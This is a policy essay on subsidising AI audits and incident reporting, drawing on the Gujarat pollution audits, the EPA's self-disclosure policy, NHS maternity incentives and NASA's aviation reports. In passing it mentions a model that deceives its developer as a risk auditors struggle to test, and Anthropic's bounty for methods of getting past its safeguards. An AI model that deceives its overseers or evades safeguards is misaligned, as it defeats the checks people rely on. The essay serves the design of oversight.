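Firms that lose an audit voucher lottery might put off an audit in the hope of winning the next round, which would make the voucher look more effective than it is. Announcing that there will be only one draw reduces that risk. Losing firms also have little reason to answer a survey, so the organisers should get applicants' permission at the start to ask auditors who their clients were. The result covers only firms that apply. To learn about the rest, a government could also randomly choose which firms receive a letter or phone call about the scheme.

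The lower use of vouchers matters more if the government wants to know whether chatbots became safer. If only a third of winners buy an audit because of the voucher, the average improvement across all winners is only a third of the improvement among those firms. Detecting it takes about nine times as many firms as it would if every winner bought an audit because of the voucher.

Even the basic trial needs a sizeable market. If 20% of the 290 firms in one group and 30% of the 290 in the other bought audits, auditors would have to complete 145 audits in a year. Singapore's testers examined 30 applications in the 15 months to May 2026. A small country would probably have to spread the lottery over several years or run it jointly with its neighbours.

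## Does a subsidised audit find and fix real problems?

A voucher lottery can show how many extra audits a subsidy buys. But an audit makes a chatbot safer only if the auditor reports the chatbot's real faults and the firm fixes them, and an ordinary voucher doesn't pay for either.

Take the 20 travel agencies that each received $16,000, of which 12 would not otherwise have bought an audit. Suppose all 12 chatbots have faults, 70% of the audits are truthful, and half of the agencies with a truthful report fix what it describes. Only about four chatbots improve, at roughly $76,000 of public money each, which is more than the $60,000 that other people gain from each one. If *t* is the share of audits that are truthful and *a* is the share of truthful reports that lead to repairs, each improvement costs

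*V* × *U* / [(*U* − *D*) × *t* × *a*].

The figures of 70% and one half are guesses, but economists have measured quantities similar to *t* for pollution audits in India and to *a* for energy audits in the US.

### Factories that chose their own auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have an annual audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Audit teams must have relevant degrees and renew their certificates every two years. No audit firm may serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off an auditor who files false reports.

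Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but the tests and visits for a textile factory, the most common type, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly chose 233 for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 carried on as before. The new system made four changes:

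- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report showed.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured the same pollutants at the same places after a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These visits were unannounced and usually came about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks best earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

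Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old system. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors chosen by the factories reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. The table gives the estimates for all the pollutants together.

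| System | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays the auditor | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Random auditor, central fund, re-checks | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories in the new system than at those in the old one. The new system is therefore unlikely to have simply attracted more honest auditors.

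Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably mattered on its own, since the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. An audit voucher has the same weakness, because it adds money without adding checks and lets the travel agency choose the most lenient auditor.

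### Why only the worst polluters cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the new system than at the others. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Much of the average difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the economists capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to about 0.11 standard deviations and was only just statistically significant.

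The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties explain why. It threatened closure or cut off the power in less than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit. An honest report therefore gave factories a strong reason to spend money on cutting pollution only if they were far over the limit.

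Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate gains of $7,300 per factory and costs of $1,300, based on several strong assumptions about the damage pollution does. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

The comparison with AI holds fairly well for the auditors, who have the same reason to please a client whether they are measuring smoke or checking a chatbot's refund advice. It is weaker for the firms. A travel agency whose chatbot fails an audit faces no regulator that can cut off its electricity, so truthful reports alone would probably do less to change its behaviour.

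### Bounties and vigilant incentives

A government could pay auditors according to what they find instead of paying a flat fee. Bova and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in their 2023 model of AI companies and licensed private regulators, which do much the same job as auditors. In the model, every company must use a regulator. The regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests, and the companies see that decision before choosing how carefully to work. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are safe only when their regulator is diligent.

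In the paper's main example, diligent work costs an auditor 1 unit more than sloppy work. A diligent auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a sloppy one never does. The government has 1.2 units to spend on each audit. It can pay a *bounty* only to auditors who catch an unsafe company, or it can pay every auditor what Bova and colleagues call a *vigilant incentive* and take it back from those who miss an unsafe company. The table shows the auditor's profit in each case.

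| How the companies behave | Bounty, diligent auditor | Bounty, sloppy auditor | Vigilant incentive, diligent auditor | Vigilant incentive, sloppy auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is diligent | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

This bounty is too small to work even when every company is unsafe, because a 60% chance of 1.2 units is worth only 0.72 and diligence costs 1. Raising it to 2 units would give a diligent auditor a profit of 0.2 if every company stayed unsafe, but companies that know their auditor is diligent start to behave. The auditor then has nobody to catch and loses the whole unit it spent on diligence, however large the bounty. It stops investing in good tests, and the companies go back to cutting corners. In the simulations, companies end up behaving as they would have with no auditors.

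The vigilant incentive pays for the deterrence itself. Against companies that respond to their auditor, the diligent auditor earns 0.2 and the sloppy one earns nothing. The payment has to exceed

*c* / (1 − *p*²),

where *c* is the extra cost of diligence and *p* is the chance that a sloppy auditor catches an unsafe company anyway. The square appears because the auditor watches two competing companies and keeps the money only by catching both. If *p* is zero, anything above 1 unit is enough. If a sloppy auditor has an even chance of catching each company, the payment must be above 1.33.

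The table also shows that the vigilant incentive works only where companies care about being caught. If companies are safe whatever the auditor does, a sloppy auditor earns six times as much as a diligent one, and the government pays for nothing. If companies ignore auditors, a diligent auditor loses money.

It also assumes that the government always finds out when an auditor has missed something. Suppose instead that it re-checks only a share *q* of audits. A sloppy auditor then keeps the payment most of the time, and diligence is worthwhile only if

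payment × *q* > *c*.

At Gujarat's re-check rate of 20%, an auditor must stand to lose more than five times what skipping work would save. An auditor who skips half the work on the travel agency's $40,000 audit saves $20,000, so more than $100,000 must be at risk. Losing the fee alone would be enough to deter this only if the government re-checked more than half of all audits.

The threat of losing future work can deter auditors from skipping work when losing the fee is not enough. An auditor in Gujarat who skipped the travel and the tests saved about 26,000 rupees. At a 20% re-check rate, deterring this would take a loss of 130,000 rupees, nearly three times the fee. But an audit team could take on up to 15 factories a year, so losing its certificate could cost it far more. Auditors may have feared this even in the first year, when the experiment set no penalty for inaccuracy. A small market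 for AI audits weakens the threat, because an auditor with two clients a year has little future income to lose.

### Acting on free advice

A company may not act on an accurate audit. The US Department of Energy has offered free energy audits to small and medium-sized manufacturers since 1976. Engineering students and their teachers visit a plant, measure things such as lighting levels and air leaks, and recommend specific projects, each with an estimated cost and annual saving. Six to nine months later, they phone to ask what the plant has done.

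Anderson and Newell (2004), in *Information programs for technology adoption*, analysed 38,920 recommendations made to 9,034 plants between 1981 and 2000. The average project cost about $7,400 and saved $5,600 a year, so it would pay for itself in well under two years. The plants carried out 53% of the recommendations. The rejected projects would have cost $186 million in total and saved $117 million a year.

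Anderson and Newell used the projects each plant accepted and rejected to estimate the longest payback period it would accept. This was under two years for 79% of plants. The median was 1.2 years, which is equivalent to requiring a return of about 80% a year on equipment that lasts ten years. Plants also reacted about 40% more strongly to a project's initial cost than to its annual savings.

Among the rejected projects for which a plant gave a reason, the most common reason was "still considering" (27%). Others included high initial cost (7%), too few staff (7%), cash flow (7%) and a poor return on investment (5%). Some of the estimated savings may also have been too optimistic, in which case the managers were right to be sceptical.

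The 53% includes work that plants would have done without an audit, such as replacing a worn-out boiler. It also includes projects that managers promised to carry out within a year and projects completed only in part. Anderson and Newell judged from the auditors' notes that the programme had prompted or brought forward most of the adopted projects, but they had no comparison group.

For AI audits, 53% looks more like an upper limit than a forecast. A plant that fixes an air leak keeps all the savings on its energy bill, whereas most of the benefit from fixing a chatbot goes to customers. Suppose an audit finds that the agency's chatbot invents cancellation terms, and that correcting this costs $10,000 but saves the agency $4,000 a year in complaints. The correction would take two and a half years to pay for itself, which is too long for most of the plants in the American data. A $6,000 grant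 for the repair would shorten that to one year, which more than half of the plants would accept.

A subsidy scheme could therefore split its money between the audit and the repair. The government might pay $16,000 when the auditor delivers the report and $6,000 when a second test shows that the chatbot gives the right terms. An agency that files the report and does nothing would not get the second payment. Paying for repairs that agencies have shown to be needed would also cost less than offering every agency a bigger voucher in advance.

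### What firms disclose when fines fall

Governments can reward firms for auditing themselves by reducing their fines. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancels the punitive part of a fine if a firm finds a violation through its own regular audits, reports it promptly, corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to stop it happening again. If the firm found the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, the EPA reduces the punitive part by 75%. The firm still has to pay back whatever it gained by breaking the rule. This resembles the EU's protection from fines for firms in its AI sandboxes, except that the American firm must first report its violation.

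The EPA pointed to high take-up as proof of success. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, examined what they had disclosed. In one group of 600 violations that the EPA highlighted, 511 came from one telephone company, GTE, which had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites.

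GTE was typical. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the roughly 3,400 violations in the EPA's self-audit cases from 1994 to 1999 with those its inspectors had found:

| Type of violation | Found by EPA enforcement | Disclosed under the Audit Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping | 17.0% | 91.5% |
| Other, including emissions | 83.0% | 8.5% |

A missing report can matter, because a fire brigade needs to know which chemicals a site holds. But the fines the EPA proposed before any reduction were also lower in the self-audit cases, which suggests that the disclosed violations were less serious.

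The policy's terms explain part of this pattern. It excludes violations that caused serious harm, or might have, and never lets a firm keep the money it saved by polluting. A firm that had put off buying an expensive filter would therefore still owe most of the penalty it feared, while a firm with a missing form could settle for little money. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 others caught breaking environmental law. It also found that firms used the policy more for violations of reporting rules than for serious violations, and that large companies used it more than small ones.

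Disclosure may have improved compliance. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, studied nearly 3,500 facilities that had disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Afterwards, the facilities complied better with the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, and inspectors scrutinised them less, especially those with good records. It is hard to know how much of the improvement reflects cleaner air, because Toffel and Short also raise the possibility that inspectors treat firms more leniently after a confession and cite them for less.

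Short and Toffel's later paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), was less encouraging about the firms that most need to change. It found that firms with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises to police themselves, and concluded that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". Regulators also need to check that firms qualify for the reward. In June 2022 the EPA's inspector general found that the agency lacked adequate controls for verifying that disclosures qualified for the policy, according to Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations*.

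If a government paid AI companies to audit themselves and report the results, it should expect the same bias. The travel agency would readily admit that its chatbot lacked a notice telling customers they were talking to a machine. It would be slower to admit that the chatbot had quoted the wrong refund terms for a year, because every customer who relied on them might then ask for compensation. Either admission would increase the number of disclosures.

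### A clearinghouse for AI audits

AI auditing now works much as Gujarat's system did before the experiment. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, says that claims about the safety of AI systems rest entirely on the company's own tests or on outside assessors it has selected. This describes most private audits, including those in the White House accord, whose signatories hire their own auditors. "Entirely" is too strong, though, because bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test some advanced models.

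The September 2026 memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposes a federal clearinghouse to stand between companies and auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, and the government would directly oversee the audit firms. The clearinghouse, not the company, would assign an auditor to each audit. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the system and help new audit firms enter the market. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to a new regulator that does its own testing because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

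The clearinghouse's assignment of auditors and shared pot of money closely match the Gujarat design. Gujarat offers little evidence that accreditation works, because every auditor there already held a certificate, yet auditors reported 29% of readings as compliant when they were not. Singapore's accreditation of testers could have the same weakness, because deployers still choose their tester and agree terms with it. The memo also compares AI companies with public companies, whose auditors are accredited by an independent board, but public companies hire and pay those auditors themselves. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market where the audited party didn't hire and pay its auditor, so the clearinghouse would go further than the public-company system it is modelled on.

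The memo's four headline recommendations don't include re-checks of the audits, though government oversight of the audit firms could include them. Re-checks were probably essential in Gujarat. Without them, an assigned auditor on a flat fee can save money by doing very little, and a company can still offer a bribe for a favourable report. Assigning auditors by lottery would also be safer than letting officials choose them, particularly if the government may be partisan, because companies would have nobody to lobby.

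A pure lottery has a drawback, however, because an auditor needs time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where this takes a lot of effort. The clearinghouse could draw an auditor with the right skills for two or three years at a time. With only a handful of accredited firms, though, there might be one or two candidates for a specialised system.

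The opt-in fee is the biggest difference. Factories in Gujarat were legally obliged to have an audit, and those in the new system could not choose their auditor. Even so, about three in ten filed no report in a given year, and the economists saw signs that these included especially dirty factories under the old system. A voluntary scheme would lose many more, because a company that expected a bad result could stay out or stop paying. If enough companies did that, the clearinghouse's income would depend on companies that were happy with its auditors.

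Subsidies could keep companies in such a scheme. A government that already planned to give the travel agency $16,000 could pay it into the clearinghouse's fund instead, and only for audits the clearinghouse had assigned. The agency would add the remaining $24,000. The government would pay no more per audit, unless it needed a bigger payment to persuade the agencies with most to hide. If an agency valued an audit at $25,000 partly because it could choose a friendly auditor, and valued a strict audit at only $15,000, the payment needed to persuade it would rise from $15,000 to $25,000. A careful agency might value the strict audit more, since business customers would have better reason to trust the certificate.

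### Re-checking without agreed measurements

The re-checks in Gujarat worked because everyone agreed on how to measure particles in smoke. The colleges used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors, at the same outlet, so a large gap between two readings was strong evidence of cheating. AI auditors rarely have results that can be compared so directly. Two honest auditors may ask a chatbot different questions, disagree about whether an answer is misleading, or get different results because the underlying model was updated between their tests.

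Even if auditors used identical methods, their results would differ somewhat by chance. Suppose the chatbot gives wrong refund terms 6% of the time, and two honest auditors each ask it 300 questions drawn at random from the same list. The error rates they find will differ by 4 percentage points or more in about 1 of every 25 such pairs of audits, so a payer that punished every gap of that size would punish some honest auditors. With 1,000 questions each, a gap that large would almost never happen by chance.

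For a chatbot like this, a clearinghouse could set up a fair re-check without much difficulty, because the airline's or agency's written terms provide the right answers. The clearinghouse would need to keep a shared bank of questions secret from the agency, save a copy of the chatbot as it was on the day of the audit, and have the second auditor test that copy. It could then use Gujarat's accuracy bonus almost unchanged.

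Where nobody agrees on the right answer, the clearinghouse could plant faults instead. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme, published by the economist Rahman in 2012, in which the payer secretly changes something and checks whether the person it hired reports the change. They didn't need this in Gujarat because pollution varies enough by itself. For AI, the clearinghouse could make a copy of a chatbot that favours some customers over others, or that reveals private data when asked in a particular way, and give it to an auditor as an ordinary job. An auditor who finds nothing has probably not looked hard enough. Planted faults would also supply the evidence needed for a vigilant incentive, because the government would know for certain that there was a fault to find.

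Planted faults test only whether auditors find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. They may be enough for refund terms, privacy leaks and discrimination, where there are many past cases. They are much less useful for the risks that most concern frontier model providers, such as a model that deceives its developer, because experts do not yet agree on how to build a realistic example or what would count as passing. If two assigned auditors disagreed about such a risk, a clearinghouse could not tell which one deserved the bonus.

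## What happens when incident reporting is paid for?

A government can check an audit by having someone test the same chatbot again. Incident reports are harder to check, because the payer sees only the incidents that somebody chose to report. Suppose the travel agency's chatbot misled 10 customers last year and the agency reported 2 of those cases. This year it reports 6. The chatbot may have misled 30 customers while the agency went on reporting one case in five. Or it may have misled 10 again while the agency reported most of them. In general,

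reports = incidents × share reported,

and the payer knows only the number on the left. More mistakes would justify a warning and more openness would justify a reward, but either would produce the same 6 reports.

### Paying by the report, the count or the system

The simplest payment is a fixed sum for each report. Suppose a government pays $200 and a report takes $120 of staff time to write. The agency gains $80 per report, so it starts reporting small mistakes it would otherwise have ignored. It can also report one fault many times. If the chatbot quoted the same wrong cancellation fee to 40 customers, a single report earns $80, but 40 near-identical ones earn almost $8,000 because the copies take little work. Staff could also spend an afternoon provoking the chatbot into mistakes and report each one as a near-harm. The agency can even profit from leaving a fault in place. If each wrong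 answer costs it $50 in complaints, it still makes $30 on each one it reports.

Serious incidents call for a much higher price. Suppose a report about wrong refund terms has a 30% chance of prompting 50 customers to claim $400 each. The agency then expects to lose $6,000 by reporting. It will report only if

*P* > *w* + *q* × *L*,

where *P* is the payment, *w* the cost of writing the report, *q* the extra chance that reporting leads to claims or penalties, and *L* their size. A $200 payment would therefore buy many reports of trivial mistakes and almost none of serious ones. If the government paid more for serious incidents, agencies would have a reason to exaggerate.

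The effect of paying individual staff to report incidents may also fade. In *A qualitative study of the reasons for low patient safety incident reporting*, nurses interviewed at Indonesian hospitals wanted better pay for reporting, but the paper cites a randomised experiment in which incentives affected motivation to report only in the short term.

Paying for a low number of incidents is worse. Suppose the government offers $10,000 to any agency with fewer than 5 incidents in a year, and the travel agency expects 12. It could spend $15,000 on repairs that cut the number to 4 and lose $5,000 overall, or it could leave 8 incidents unreported and keep the whole $10,000. The government receives 4 reports either way, so it can no longer use them to find the worst chatbots.

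A payment for a working reporting system does not depend on the number of reports. Suppose the agency gets $5,000 a year for having a complaints form, a log and an employee who reviews every complaint, which together cost $3,000 to run properly. If the payer asks only for a written policy, the agency can collect the money with an inbox that nobody reads.

To prevent this, the payer could send ten test complaints a year from invented customers and pay only if the agency reports at least eight. An agency that catches 90% of complaints would pass 93% of the time and gain about $1,650 a year on average, while one that catches half would pass about 5% of the time. But test complaints, unlike real ones, don't expose the agency to claims, so if its staff learn to recognise them, the agency can report the tests and withhold the real cases.

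### England's maternity scheme

England's National Health Service (NHS) has paid hospitals partly for reporting incidents since 2018. NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, pay into a common fund for negligence claims, which NHS Resolution manages. Under its Maternity Incentive Scheme, each trust pays an extra 10% on top of its maternity contribution. A trust that certifies it has taken ten safety actions gets the 10% back, plus a share of the money other trusts forfeit. NHS Resolution has a strong motive to prevent harm, since maternity accounted for £2.5 billion of the £4.9 billion cost of clinical negligence in 2024/25.

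The actions cover matters such as staffing, training and investigating deaths. The tenth, as worded in NHS Resolution's *We're joining up with national maternity champions*, was to report "100% of qualifying 2017/18 incidents" to the Early Notification scheme, which covers babies who may have suffered a severe brain injury at birth. The rebate depends on reporting every qualifying case, however many there are, so a trust gains nothing by inventing cases and risks losing the rebate by hiding them.

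Paying for incident reporting works only if the payer has another way to count the cases. NHS Resolution compares trusts' submissions with several national sources, including the National Neonatal Research Database, which holds records from neonatal units. Babies with brain injuries normally go to these units, so their cases normally appear in the database even if the trust fails to report them.

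All 132 eligible trusts took part in the first year, according to NHS Resolution's *Positive first year for collaborative maternity incentive scheme*. This is unsurprising, because every trust had already paid the 10% and could get it all back only by certifying. At first 75 trusts (57%) passed, and the rest received smaller sums tied to improvement plans. NHS Resolution's March 2026 evaluation gives a first-year pass rate of 53%, or about 70 trusts, presumably because some later lost their pass. By the sixth year, 2024/25, 102 of 120 trusts passed, and their payments into the scheme ranged from £140,000 to £3.86 million, according to Patient Safety Learning's *A year in the Maternity Incentive Scheme 2024/25* (2025).

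### False certificates

Trusts assessed themselves, and some early certificates were wrong. Shrewsbury and Telford Hospital NHS Trust received its money while the Care Quality Commission, the hospital regulator, was examining it. The Independent reported that the Commission later rated the trust and its maternity services inadequate. In the *Maternity Incentive Scheme Statement* (March 2020), the chief executive admitted that the trust lacked the evidence for its first two returns. The trust repaid £953,000. Seven trusts had to return £8.5 million in all, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Hospitals forced to repay millions*, which summarises The Independent's reporting.

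Patient Safety Learning's *Trusts lose out on cash after safety 'mis-declarations'* (2022) lists four returns in which trusts wrongly claimed five to seven of the ten actions. Over the first four years, 24 trusts had to repay money, 18 of them more than once, according to the BBC's *NHS trust wrongly claimed £5m for maternity care*.

Repayment alone is a weak deterrent, because a trust that has to return £1 million is no worse off financially than if it had admitted failing. If NHS Resolution caught half of all false claims, a false claim for £1 million would still bring in £500,000 on average. NHS Resolution also warned trusts that it might refer incorrect declarations to other health authorities, which may have worried boards more than having to repay the money.

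Some wrong returns understated a trust's results. In the sixth year, outside verification raised the results of 18 trusts and lowered none. The rules had 155 separate requirements in the fifth year, so some trusts probably misread them.

At first, the trust's board and chief executive signed the return, and NHS Resolution compared parts of it with national data. NHS Resolution later set up external verification for three actions: reviewing babies' deaths, submitting maternity data and reporting brain injuries. Outsiders can check all three from records that national bodies already hold. NHS Resolution also began asking trusts to re-examine past returns, and the number of downgrades fell.

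These checks still missed problems that an inspector found. Leeds Teaching Hospitals certified all ten actions two years running and received about £4.9 million. NHS Resolution asked the trust to look again at its returns only after the Care Quality Commission rated its maternity services inadequate in June 2025. Leeds repaid the money. After admitting the failure, it applied for support from a separate fund and received £2.1 million, which reduced its net loss to about £2.8 million.

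### Did the scheme make births safer?

The evaluation found no statistically significant link between passing and outcomes such as stillbirths. Nearly all trusts now meet most of the actions, so there is little difference between them to study. Perinatal deaths fell in England over the period, but many other programmes were running at the same time.

Reported cases of a type of brain injury caused by lack of oxygen have also fallen recently. There may be fewer injuries, or trusts may be reporting a smaller share of them. The second explanation is less likely because the scheme pays trusts to report every qualifying case. Comparing the reports with the neonatal database could help settle the question.

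The money did get the attention of hospital boards. *Seven lessons for financial incentivisation schemes in healthcare*, from THIS Institute, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, draws on 35 interviews with people who ran the scheme or worked under it. The interviewees broadly agreed that it had made maternity safety a higher priority, but its effect on daily practice was less obvious. In *NHS Resolution Maternity Incentive Scheme report*, Clark reports that some staff said proving compliance had become an "industry" that took time away from patients.

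The all-or-nothing rule caused some of the trouble. A trust that has paid in £1 million and completed nine of the ten actions earns back the whole £1 million by completing the tenth, while a trust that has completed five earns nothing for a sixth. Interviewees described some trusts giving up and others putting great effort into small items while more important problems waited. NHS Resolution softened the rule by giving £47.2 million to trusts that fell short, to help them improve.

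Paying for each action separately would create a different problem. If reporting were worth a tenth of a $50,000 grant, a company could skip it, keep $45,000 and avoid the claims its reports might provoke. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a company that hid incidents would risk the whole grant. As a compromise, the payer could reward most practices separately but pay nothing to a company that fails a check of its reporting.

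For 2026/27, NHS Resolution has replaced the ten actions with six broader areas and cut the detailed requirements to 36. Its *Maternity (Perinatal) Incentive Scheme Year 8* (2026) also describes plans for trusts to review each other and for patients to review services. Those reviews could catch failures of care that national records don't show, though trusts have some reason to be lenient with each other.

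### Bonuses for low injury counts

Many American employers have rewarded workers for low rates of reported injuries, the outcome that is easiest to fake. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) distinguishes these programmes from those that reward behaviour, such as suggesting safety improvements. From a 2010 survey, GAO estimated that 22% of manufacturers had programmes of the first type and 14% had programmes of the second, according to ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012). About 25% had at least one type, so roughly one in ten had both.

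Rewards for low injury rates put pressure on injured workers not to report. Suppose ten workers each get $500 if the group goes a quarter without a recorded injury. A worker who reports a cut hand loses $500 and costs the other nine $4,500 in total, which gives them a reason to discourage the report.

GAO warned that such bonuses may discourage injury reporting, but it found only six studies on the question and relied largely on what experts told it. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, uses employers' injury records to decide where to enforce the rules, so bonuses that discourage reporting could steer inspectors away from dangerous workplaces.

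Some later evidence points the same way. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, describes an insurance incentive for farms. Injury claims fell after it was introduced, but claims for injuries causing 30 or more days off work did not. A farmer might not report a sprained wrist in order to keep a discount, but would probably still claim for a month off work. According to the review, the pattern is consistent with some under-reporting. Alternatively, the incentive might have prevented only minor injuries. The review describes the overall evidence on economic incentives as limited.

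Insurance can discourage incident reporting even without a special bonus. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*, a study of South Korean workers, attributes under-reporting there to employers' wish to avoid penalties and keep insurance costs down.

The farm result suggests a test for AI. If a payment scheme makes chatbots safer, serious incidents should fall along with minor ones. If reports fall only for minor incidents, the payer should suspect that companies are underreporting them.

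OSHA prefers rewards for taking part in safety work. According to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012), it recommends incentives for identifying hazards or joining investigations of near misses, including rewards as small as T-shirts for safety committee members. The travel agency could likewise thank the employee who spots a false answer instead of paying a bonus for a quarter without complaints.

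### Protection instead of payment

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system carried the warning to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began collecting the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System pays nothing and works as follows:

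1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report within ten days of the event.
2. NASA removes the reporter's name and returns a dated slip as proof of the report.
3. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it imposes no fine or suspension on a person who can produce the slip.

The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or people the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The FAA also may not use the reports themselves as evidence, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

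Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude, the FAA has a 10% chance of finding out, and a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000 in pay. A report that prevents the suspension is worth $2,000 to the pilot, and the government spends only the time needed to process it. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, each of which may reveal a confusing chart or a badly placed runway sign. The number of reports is not a measure of how often such mistakes happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

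NASA cannot punish pilots who report incidents and does not pass on their names, whereas the EPA reduced fines for companies that reported their own violations directly to it.

This kind of protection does little for someone who faces no penalty, such as the travel agency, which no regulator would fine for an invented refund rule.

### Incident reports about AI

The aviation arrangement fits an argument in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which studied nine safety-critical US industries. They distinguish two goals for reporting: learning from incidents and holding companies responsible for them. Few systems achieve both, because people will not volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems. For AI, an institute that tests models but cannot punish anyone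 could run the learning system.

They also argue for collecting reports from many kinds of people, because knowledge of an incident may be spread along the supply chain. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for groups including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. In the travel agency's case, the customer knows what the chatbot promised, the agency knows its own terms, and the provider may know that other deployers have had the same fault. Existing public databases get little help from companies, and most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

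Fear of litigation probably deters deployers from reporting more than fear of fines does, because a regulator can waive its own fines but cannot easily cancel what a company owes a misled customer such as Moffatt. Wei and Heim list clearer legal rules for reporting among the issues that designers should settle.

A law could instead keep the report out of court while letting customers use their own emails and chat transcripts as evidence. In the US, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 similarly protects reports that hospitals send to certified safety organisations, but not patients' medical records.

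Such a law would allow much smaller payments. In the earlier example, the agency would report its wrong refund terms only if it were paid more than $6,120. If legal protection cut the extra chance of claims from 30% to 5%, a little over $1,120 would be enough. Some customers would then never learn that the agency owed them money, so the law should also require the agency to contact the people it misled. That would add back some of the cost, although refunding customers directly is usually cheaper than fighting their claims.

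Public payments for AI incident reports do not appear to exist yet. None of the schemes in China, Singapore, the UK, South Korea and the EU offers them. The closest equivalent is the bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find weaknesses in its own system. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for general methods of getting past its safeguards. But Wei and Heim do not count such weaknesses as incidents. Bounty reports also go to the company responsible, which can keep them private.

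Governments have mostly chosen to require incident reports rather than pay for them. In July 2025 Wei and Heim found that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California passed one that September, and several bills before Congress would add a federal mandate. Payments could still be useful for near-harms and for small deployers, which these rules mostly leave out. US workplace rules already treat serious cases differently, requiring employers to tell OSHA about a death within eight hours and an amputation within 24, according to *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a systematic review.

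A payer would still need something like the neonatal database to estimate how many incidents a company had not reported. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that the FAA received reports of 91% of them. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other sources contributed, and some reported the same collisions.

Such duplicates can reveal the number of missing reports. Suppose the travel agency reports 40 incidents, its customers report 30 to a public database, and 12 appear on both lists. The agency has reported 12 of the 30 incidents that customers noticed, or 40%. If that rate holds for all incidents, there were about 100. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from how many tagged animals turn up in a second catch. In general, if *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the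 number of incidents on both, the estimated total is

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

A government could then pay agencies according to the estimated share of incidents they report, for example $5,000 to any agency above 80%. The estimate will be too high if serious incidents are more likely to appear in both the agency's reports and the public complaint database. A few cases could also change a small agency's result a lot, so the government might have to combine several years of data. And an agency could raise its score by copying complaints from the public database, so the government should count a match only if the agency reported the incident before the customer's complaint became public.

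## Does adoption last after the payments end?

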